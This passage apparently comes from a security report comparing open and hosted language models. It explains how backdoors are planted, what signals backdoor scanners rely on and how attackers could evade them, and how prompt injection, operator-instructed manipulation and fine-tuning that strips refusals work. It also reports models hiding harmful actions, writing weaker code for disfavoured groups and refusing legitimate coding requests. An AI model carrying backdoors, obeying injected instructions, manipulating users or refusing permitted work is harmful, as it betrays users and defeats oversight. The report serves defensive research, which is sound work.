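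The trigger can be a date rather than something the user types. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment called SilentCall, in which Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to behave correctly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year. After that, the agents leaked login details in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their replies. A buyer who tested such an agent the year before would not see the leak. In the same experiment, however, software that monitored the agents' tool use could catch the leak as it happened.

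Fine-tuning can also trigger a backdoor, according to work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A hospital could check a model, find it harmless, and then activate the backdoor by training the model on the hospital's medical notes.

An attacker may not need to upload a model. Developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, so someone can publish poisoned pages and wait for a developer to pick them up. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models get larger, both in the main round of training and in fine-tuning, so the largest developers get little protection from their size. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the text instead, ten times as much training text would require ten times as many poisoned pages.

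Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this can also happen by accident, when someone fine-tunes a model on a dataset without knowing that it contains poisoned examples. Hosted models carry this risk too, because the companies that sell them also collect text from the internet.

All of this is laboratory evidence. It shows that people with modest resources can build these backdoors, but it does not show how many are in circulation.

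### What attackers have done to real users

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied the real model's description almost word for word. It differed mainly in telling users to run a script. On Windows, the script secretly downloaded a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attack failed on Macs and Linux machines.

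The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these figures were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of victims is therefore unknown and may be far lower than the download count. The inflated count itself did harm, because people often take popularity as a sign of safety. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same malicious script, several of them named after well-known DeepSeek and Qwen models. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository.

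The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported that Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's library, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. A suspicious issue may be only a file format that could run code, so this figure is weak evidence of how many uploaders meant harm. Another firm, JFrog, found just over 100 models that could run code of the uploader's choosing on the user's computer.

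The other big campaign of 2026 hit ClawHub, a public marketplace of add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. These add-ons, called skills, teach the agent new tasks or connect it to other services, and by default anyone could upload one. Oren Yomtov of Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign, SC Media reported. Some posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and installed password-stealing software on Macs and Windows machines, according to The Hacker News (2026).

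A malicious skill can do a lot of damage because the agent doesn't isolate it. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill gets the agent's full authority, including access to accounts where the agent is already logged in. Snyk, another security company, investigated a case in which the malicious skill led the user, rather than the agent, to run the harmful code.

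Counts of malicious skills vary widely. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* found at least 1,184 on ClawHub, more than three times Koi's figure, though it counted later. Counts also depend on the definition. Snyk (2026) audited 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another site, and reported 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline. But according to a summary on daily.dev, the researchers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, while 36.82% of the skills, which works out at 1,467, had at least one security flaw of any kind. The Next Web reported about 900 for the same research. The 76 confirmed payloads are the best guide to how many people set out to steal something, because the larger figures mostly measure carelessness.

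The ClawHub attacks also have little to do with open weights. Snyk's audit covered add-ons for Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's hosted models, as well as for OpenClaw. Keeping every model's weights secret would not have protected anyone who installed a malicious skill. The fake OpenAI repository is more relevant because it exploited people's habit of downloading models, but even there an ordinary Windows program did the stealing.

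The attacks documented on real users differ from the ones that worry researchers most. Criminals probably prefer malware because it pays immediately, whereas a backdoor in a model does nothing until the right person types the right phrase. That preference may change as people let agents handle more of their money and passwords. Backdoors are designed to go unnoticed, so some may already be in use without anyone having detected them.

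### Can users check what they have downloaded?

Supporters of open release rightly reply that users can examine an open model, whereas customers of a hosted one have to take the provider's word. Some checks are easy, but they test for something narrower than whether the model is safe.

The simplest check uses a file fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. If the bookkeeper from the earlier example finds that the fingerprint of her copy matches the one on the developer's website, she can be practically certain that nobody changed the file on its way to her.

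She still doesn't know whether the developer's own file is safe. If poisoned web pages put a backdoor into the model during training, or the developer planted one on purpose, the original and her copy both contain it and their fingerprints match.

Where she found the published fingerprint also matters. Whoever copied OpenAI's page could have posted the fingerprint of the malicious files on it, and every victim's copy would have matched. Digital signatures fix this. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one, so an impostor who copies the page still can't forge the signature. Yet Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of who built them.

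Compression makes it harder to check whether a downloaded model has been altered. Rounding a model's weights changes the file, so a stranger's four-bit version can never match the original's fingerprint. Developers typically publish only the full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the small versions that most people use. Fingerprints therefore don't help many people with ordinary computers, who need them most. Amazon avoids this problem with Ergo by supplying compressed versions itself, and other developers could do the same.

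Chat templates are easier to check because people can read them. A user can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the developer's, and Fogel and colleagues have published a tool that does this. But many differences are harmless. Companies edit templates to add their own instructions or make a model safer, and the tool would flag those edits too. The researchers also describe a scanner that looks for the typical structure of a backdoor. It would have caught both of the altered files they checked, but they warn that a skilled attacker could disguise the structure.

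Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, wants developers to sign their templates and says none of the necessary measures is technically difficult. This seems right. A signature would let a user accept an edited template from a company they trust and reject one from a stranger, which a plain comparison can't do.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

No one can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, so a scanner has to get the model to produce signs of one. Microsoft published the best-known attempt in February 2026. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and relies on some patterns that backdoored models share.

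Poisoned models memorise the examples used to poison them unusually well. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, they often recite poisoned examples, including the trigger. The trigger also changes what happens inside the model. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word affects the next one, handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the message. The output becomes much more predictable too, because the model is producing the attacker's chosen response.

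A model also often responds to only part of its trigger phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger worked about half the time. The scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact wording.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner based on this. It makes the model generate text under 510 different settings and collects strings that keep recurring. It then places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and combines three measurements into a score: how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the prompt, how random the output is, and how likely the model's usual answer still is. A real trigger should score low on all three. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

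The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence. It also caught five of the six that had learned to write insecure code, which are harder to detect because the bad output is different every time. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Those results are good but limited. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the thirteen. The scanner is also untested on models as large as Ergo, which has nearly eighty times as many weights as the largest model tested. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The team also concedes that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore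 near misses, which would remove one of the scanner's signals.

The last step is also difficult because it requires a measure of whether behaviour has changed enough. The team used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and they note that others could design more. But it is hard to say what measure would detect the bookkeeper's model, which approves one company's invoices and is otherwise normal.

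Triggers based on meaning are a particular problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 text samples drawn from the model related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have set it off. The test was of the general idea of finding triggers by free sampling, and it used much shorter outputs and fewer settings than Microsoft's scanner, so it doesn't show how the complete scanner would have done. It does suggest that sampling is much more likely to turn up a fixed phrase than a theme.

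Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task. They already knew what the hidden behaviour was and searched inside the model for the situation that would trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to detect an altered model when it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers did this almost perfectly from the model's internal activity, without anyone knowing the trigger. But the models came from a laboratory, and an attacker who trained against such a classifier or used a different family of models might get past it.

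Another approach needs no access to the weights. Hasan and Hossain ask the model something ordinary, such as how to make coffee, and feed its answer back as the next question, up to ten times. They hoped the conversation would drift towards whatever the model had learned in fine-tuning. In August 2026 they reported that this exposed five of their six backdoored models, while asking the same question ten times exposed only one. Starting from any one question, the method worked only 19.2% of the time, but a user can try twenty questions and needs only one to succeed.

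But the test strongly favoured the method. Four-fifths of the examples used to train these models were backdoor examples, compared with the 1% to 3% that the researchers consider realistic. When a model like this writes both sides of a conversation, it imitates the users in its training data, most of whom typed triggers. Hasan and Hossain say that the method may work much less well at realistic levels, which they didn't test. Their backdoors were also easy to spot because they printed the name of an attack. A user would have far more trouble recognising a subtly wrong answer.

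Self-feeding also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2, whose output had drifted to the topic of surveillance. The researchers report this as 0.17% of the queries sent to clean models. For someone deciding whether to use a model, the more relevant figure is that the method wrongly flagged one clean model in six. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both errors and still caught the same five models, but the researchers worked that out after seeing the results, so the four-step limit needs a fresh test.

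### Why most alarms could be false

When poisoned models are rare, even a good scanner can flag more clean models than poisoned ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hub has 10,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It would flag 9 poisoned models and about 200 clean ones.

| | Scanner raises an alarm | Scanner finds nothing | Total |
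|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean models | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

The scanner catches nine of the ten poisoned models, but it also flags about 200 clean ones, so only around one alarm in 23 is real. A hub that deleted every flagged model would mostly penalize people who had uploaded clean models, and staff who investigated one false alarm after another might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

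A clean result is more useful, because it lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. That is probably good enough for a hobbyist, but a bank might still worry about a poisoned model that passes, especially if the attacker tested it against the same scanner before uploading it.

The answer depends heavily on how common poisoned models are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were poisoned, the same scanner would give 900 true alarms and 180 false ones, so a flagged model would probably be poisoned. Hugging Face hosts about 180,000 repositories of GGUF models. If nearly all of them are clean, a scanner that wrongly flags 2% of clean models would give about 3,600 false alarms.

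If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about eight of the nine true alarms and only four of the 200 false ones. But two scanners that look for similar signs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Microsoft's scanner returns the suspected trigger, so a person can try it and see what the model does, which is much quicker than investigating a warning alone.

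### How to find out how common poisoned models are

Nobody knows how many tampered templates are in circulation, which Fogel calls an open question, and the number of poisoned weights is even harder to establish. But researchers could make good progress on both questions with existing methods.

A search for tampering should start with chat templates. In April 2026, Hugging Face's 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, because most uploaders copy an existing one. A small team could compare them all with the developers' originals and read any that differed. This would give a nearly complete count of one kind of tampering on the largest hub, and repeating it each month would show whether the problem was growing.

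A survey of weights would need a random sample. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, researchers must examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned model, and more if their scanner misses some. They should also have colleagues secretly mix in models with known backdoors, at realistic levels of poisoning and with triggers based on meaning as well as fixed phrases. Otherwise, if the survey found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the hub was clean or the scanner didn't work. Popular models deserve extra attention because one bad copy can reach many people, but the fake OpenAI repository shows that download counts can be unreliable.

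Someone would then have to work out what each confirmed backdoor was for, because some are not attacks on users. Two of the poisoned models in Microsoft's test, for example, were already on Hugging Face, where a researcher had uploaded them with the word "backdoor" in their names. Some developers also plant secret phrases so that they can recognise copies of their own work.

The most persuasive evidence would be a well-documented case in which a person lost money or data because a model's weights or template had been altered. Investigators would need the exact file the victim ran and a record of what the agent did, and they would have to show that the developer's original behaves differently under the same conditions. Few people who run models at home keep such records, so if this has already happened, the victim may well have blamed a stolen password.

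## Can an unaltered model be steered against its user?

An unaltered model can be steered against its user, usually with less skill than it takes to tamper with a download. The bookkeeper who has checked her file's fingerprint knows that nobody changed the model on its way to her, but it can still follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. The business that runs the model can set it up to exploit her, and its developer may have trained a slant into it. In tests, a few American hosted models resist strangers' instructions best, but resistance varies so much among both open and hosted models that openness is probably not the main cause of the differences.

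### Instructions hidden in an email

A man asks his AI assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. One new message looks like an advertisement but contains an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys and reports that nothing needs his attention. He misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a scenario like this in a public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

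This is agent hijacking, also known as indirect prompt injection. It works because a model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the email as one stretch of text, with no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only content to read. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's AI testing body and part of the standards agency NIST. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system fails to keep its own instructions separate from outside data. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in emails, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

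The damage depends on the agent's permissions. In simulations, CAISI got agents to download and run a program from an untrusted address, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and email a suspicious link to everyone the user was meeting that day.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how hard the attacker tries. CAISI's early experiments used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the hardest models to hijack. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. After CAISI and British government testers wrote new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model is long out of date, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust any low success rate measured against a fixed list of attacks.

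### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

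*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports a test of whether agents could be made to give away two-factor codes, the one-time numbers that confirm a login. DeepSeek's R1 attempted it in 37% of cases and the American models in 4%. These rates are more informative than their ratio, because an agent that tries to give away login codes in 4% of cases isn't safe either.

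The announcement was also political. The US Commerce Secretary used it to declare that "American AI dominates", while CAISI described the results as preliminary and said its measurements had "methodological limitations", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The ninefold difference on the login codes is too large to be explained by the announcement's political tone. But the tests covered only one Chinese developer, and gpt-oss, one of the American models, is also open-weight. The results therefore provide evidence about DeepSeek's models in 2025 but little about open models in general.

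In July 2026, CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, could be hijacked in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. The attacks came by all three routes and tried to get the model to carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, task and route, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice scenarios, then used the most successful one on new scenarios. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

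CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the hosted American ones. This second test covered only one task and one route, so a wider test could change the ranking. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models.

The comparison with American models is also flawed. CAISI explains in an appendix that it tested the hosted models with their providers' service-level safeguards on, and the open models with none. The results fairly represent what people get if they use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI and run GLM-5.2 on their own servers without adding protection. But they don't show whether GLM-5.2 did worse because of its training or because it lacked such safeguards.

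### A contest with 464 attackers

Many more people worked on the problem in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $40,000 in prizes for hijacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email, some wrote code, and others operated a computer by looking at the screen. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final answer. The organisers hid the models' names so that contestants wouldn't just target those with bad reputations.

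The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They hijacked every model at least once, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports. The four open models were Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's SecAlign-70B.

The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the least resistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were both hosted. Attacks worked 0.5% of the time on Claude, 4.8% on Kimi K2 and 8.5% on Gemini. Gemini was especially vulnerable when operating a computer, which three of the open models couldn't attempt because they don't process images. It would still have been the least resistant without those tasks.

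A 0.5% success rate still matters when an attacker can send unlimited emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attackers would usually find it harder than the contestants did, because the contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Several companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, also helped design the scenarios and employed some of the paper's authors.

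The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, plus two new ones. These rates are higher because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

| Model | Weights | Share of the collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Hosted only | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted only | 45% |
| Kimi K2, answering directly | Open | 35% |
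| Kimi K2, reasoning first | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hosted only | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hosted only | 2.5% |

Google cut the success rate of attacks by almost two-thirds from one Gemini generation to the next, while keeping the weights closed. General ability doesn't explain the ranking well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often in the contest. Across all the models, the link between ability and resistance was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more.

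Attack success rates for open and hosted models also overlap in newer tests. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a November benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, reports success rates of 23% for DeepSeek V3.1, 21% for Claude Sonnet 4, 17% for Kimi K2.5, 13% for GLM-5 and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5, an open model, did better than Claude Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

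Operators can easily improve these figures by adding a reminder to the prompt. In *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks in a simulated workplace chat hijacked the open DeepSeek V4 Flash 43% of the time without the reminder and about 11% with it. The reminder helped Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash much less, lowering its rate from 87% to 71%. DeepSeek's improvement was also smaller against attacks that the benchmark generated itself, from 27% to 14%. A reminder is worth adding, but a 14% hijacking rate is still too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

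### Chatbots that operators set up to exploit people

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an operator instructs a chatbot to collect personal details. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each combining one of three open models with one of four sets of instructions. The first set was ordinary. The second told the chatbot to ask openly for personal information at every turn, and the third told it to help with the user's request before asking. The fourth told it to sympathise, tell short stories about other people's experiences and promise confidentiality.

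Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. The researchers told them its real purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

All three manipulative versions collected more personal data than the ordinary one. Over 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed some, compared with 24% of those who instead got a form requesting it in return for a more personalised chat. Comparing them with the form somewhat exaggerates the effect, because people saw the form before any conversation could draw them in. The ordinary chatbot is the better control. Most people told it almost nothing about themselves, though it also rarely asked.

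The two blunter versions collected the most data but made people suspicious. The researchers could confirm that 40 participants had given false details, 33 of them to one of these two versions. The sympathetic version collected less, but participants trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot, and about as few said they had lied to it. A real fraudster might prefer the sympathetic version because the answers are more often true and people are less likely to complain.

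People mostly gave away mild details. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health and income less often. The participants were also paid volunteers in a university study, which may have made them more open than they would be on an unfamiliar website.

Operators can also steer users' decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 233 people who faced financial choices, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. Each person talked to a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim, or an agent with a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative agents significantly shifted people's preferences, and the one without the tactics could be just as effective. A shop that wants to push an expensive product may therefore only need to give its chatbot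 that aim.

It would be unethical to run the experiment that matters most, in which a chatbot tries to talk people out of their savings. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with concealed incentives, excluded illegal and extreme harms and told participants about the deception at the end. The trials so far are good evidence that operators can influence people in a short conversation, but they can't show how much money people could lose, or how much harm they could suffer, over months with a chatbot they have come to rely on.

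Labeling manipulative tactics as they appear might protect users. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which everyone talks to the same manipulative agent, but only some people see notes on its tactics. A dishonest operator won't add such notes to its own website, so they would have to come from the user's browser or other software the operator doesn't control.

Openness makes little difference to whether an operator can turn a model against its users. Zhan and colleagues chose open models to keep participants' conversations on their university's computers, and in preliminary tests GPT-4 gave similar answers under the same instructions. The models refused when told outright to ask for personal data, but complied when the researchers reworded the instructions. OpenAI's store offers over three million custom chatbots that other people have set up. Openness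 matters once a harmful chatbot is available, because OpenAI can remove one from its store, while one that runs on the operator's own server stays up until the operator or the authorities take it down.

### Slant that the developer trained in

Most of the evidence on built-in slant concerns Chinese models and subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Such answers were still uncommon in English. Ticong reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with these narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

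Language can matter even more. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. (CAISI had enlarged its question set, so these figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.) A London company that checked the model only in English would miss most of the slant its Chinese-speaking customers get.

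Refusing to answer is another form of slant. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 accurate statements critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless requests but only 18% of requests about these statements. For ten of the 19 models, the two rates differed by less than ten percentage points.

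Kimi K3's rate fell by 64 points in the same test, but some of that drop came from a filter on Moonshot's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts. Someone who runs Kimi K3 at home doesn't have that filter. Tests through a developer's own service can therefore make a model look more censored than its weights are.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from other models on 100 questions about China, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud business did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. Perhaps Amazon's settings removed the slant, or perhaps part of it came from the service the researchers used to reach the other version. DeepSeek's service can't explain all of the slant, because CAISI ran the weights itself and still found it.

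An informed user can easily notice slanted answers about Tiananmen, but not worse code. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested the downloaded R1 on 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, who the code was for. It made 30,250 requests, trying each task five times with each of 121 variations. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports severe flaws in 19% of the answers when the request named no customer, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

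The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on 250 answers, and a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a jump of that size in about two of the 121 variations. The Tibet variation also changes two details at once, the industrial system and the place. Another AI model graded the code, and it agreed with a human on whether an answer was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 cases CrowdStrike checked. But chance is a less likely explanation for why the significantly worse results included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

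In a follow-up example, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe security holes. In the version CrowdStrike describes in detail, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. Sometimes its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the work, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran only the model's weights, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

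CrowdStrike suspects that the bad code is a side effect of R1's training and thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to treat certain groups as bad. The model could then have learned to associate those groups' names with bad behaviour in general, including careless programming. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike admits that it doesn't have the information to settle the matter.

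The website is insecure whatever the developer's motive, but the motive affects the remedy. A developer could fix an accidental flaw once somebody reports it, but would only hide a deliberate one better. The problem also spreads to derived models. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases, so a buyer who sees the name Llama may also be getting some of R1's politics.

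American developers also choose what their models will and won't say, and most of these studies use American or other Western models for comparison. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment* acknowledges that a different comparison set might give different results. This is a fair objection to any measure of which model is "unusual", but it matters little when a model denies a well-documented massacre or leaves an administrator's page unlocked.

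### Is openness itself the cause?

Releasing a model's weights does not change them, so with the same settings the model gives the same answers before and after release. Release therefore does not make the model itself more likely to follow a stranger's instructions. If open models do worse, the reason must be how their developers trained them, what safeguards surround them, or what attackers can do with a copy.

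Training is the best-supported explanation for why some models are easier to hijack than others. Results differ greatly between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, although both have published weights, and between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, although neither can be downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents to businesses, which gives them a strong commercial reason to train against hijacking. A developer that competes mainly on price and test scores may spend less on this training.

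Missing service-level safeguards probably contribute too, though nobody has measured by how much. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks, in which a user tricks the model into giving forbidden help, because a local installation lacks the "risk control system" that the company's own service has. It advises businesses that use open models to add something similar. In hijacking, however, the user is the victim, and a filter that looks for requests about weapons won't necessarily detect a polite instruction to mark an email as read.

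Releasing a model's weights could itself do harm by letting attackers practice. A person with the weights can try a million attacks on a private machine, with no provider to notice and close the account, and can use the model's internal calculations to guide the search. CAISI's tailored attacks improved so much on the standard ones that unlimited practice could be a real advantage. The contest didn't measure this advantage because all the participants worked through the same website.

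Rehearsing on a weak open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong hosted one, though. None of the collected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The people most at risk are therefore those who use the same open model or a similarly weak one.

Open weights also help defenders. CrowdStrike could rule out a hidden filter only because it ran R1 itself, and a customer of a hosted model has no way to rule one out. An operator can also train an open model further to resist hijacking without waiting for its developer.

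### The comparison that would separate the causes

Existing studies mostly compare one company's bare model with another company's complete service. To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and give attackers the same number of attempts in every case.

| What to compare | What to hold constant | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|---|
| An open model with and without a protective filter | The weights, the agent's tools and the attackers' access | Missing service-level safeguards |
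| Open and hosted models, all without filters | The agent's tools and the attackers' access | Training |
| Attackers who have the weights and attackers who can only send messages | The model and its filter | Openness itself |

The middle row requires help from the companies behind the hosted models. That is realistic, since CAISI tested the abilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in July using versions with the service-level safeguards turned off. It could run its hijacking tests on the same versions. If GLM-5.2 then did as well as they did, its deficit would be due to the missing filter, which any competent operator could add. If it still did worse, Z.ai would need to train it better.

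Only the last row bears on whether to publish weights at all. It should use tailored attacks, because people who have the weights can't make use of them if the attacks come from a fixed list. A large gap in that row would mean that releasing the weights carries a risk that neither better training nor a filter has removed. A small gap would mean that users should choose a model by its test results and the protection around it, with little regard to whether they can download it.

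To test for slant, researchers should give the same questions and programming tasks, in Chinese and English, to the downloaded weights, the developer's own service and another company's service. If the developer also publishes the version from before the final rounds of training, researchers should test that too. If that earlier version is already slanted, the slant probably came from the text the model learned from. If only the later version is slanted, the developer's later training introduced the slant, intentionally or not.

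## Do safeguards survive once the weights are public?

Trained refusals do not survive, because people who have a model's weights can remove the refusals. This worked on all 21 open models in the broadest recent test. Giving a model knowledge it never learned is harder, so the best defence so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. But researchers estimate that even this can be undone for less than $100 of computing on small models, and leaving material out does little against fraud.

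### Removing refusals, on purpose or by accident

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified 21 open models in nine ways and then asked them for help with harmful requests. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, led the work. The team scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied and how specific and convincing it was. After the most damaging modification, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of Meta's Llama that other researchers had hardened to resist such changes.

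The team counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that condition, the result would have meant much less, because a model that complies with harmful requests but has almost no knowledge is of little use to a criminal. The most "harmful" version of one model had its knowledge score fall from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models were small, with at most about 8 billion weights. In preliminary tests, larger models were no safer after modification: those with 32 billion and 70 billion weights scored 0.86 and 0.93. The study included no model the size of Ergo, but nothing in these results suggests that Ergo's refusals would hold better.

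The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) likewise concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the Waterloo researchers, says in *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Fine-tuning a hosted model can also weaken its refusals, but the provider can inspect the training examples.

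A company can also weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless material, as a business would to adapt a model to its own work, and the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. An ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 may overstate the usual damage, because the team tried many training settings and reported the worst result.

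A travel company that trains a model on its brochures could therefore give its customers an assistant that answers requests the original model would have refused. The company wouldn't notice unless it repeated the safety tests, and the original developer's published test results would no longer apply.

### Training a model to resist changes

Some developers try to make refusals harder to remove. During training, they simulate an attacker fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and measure how much its refusals weaken. They then adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack makes less progress. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should be slow.

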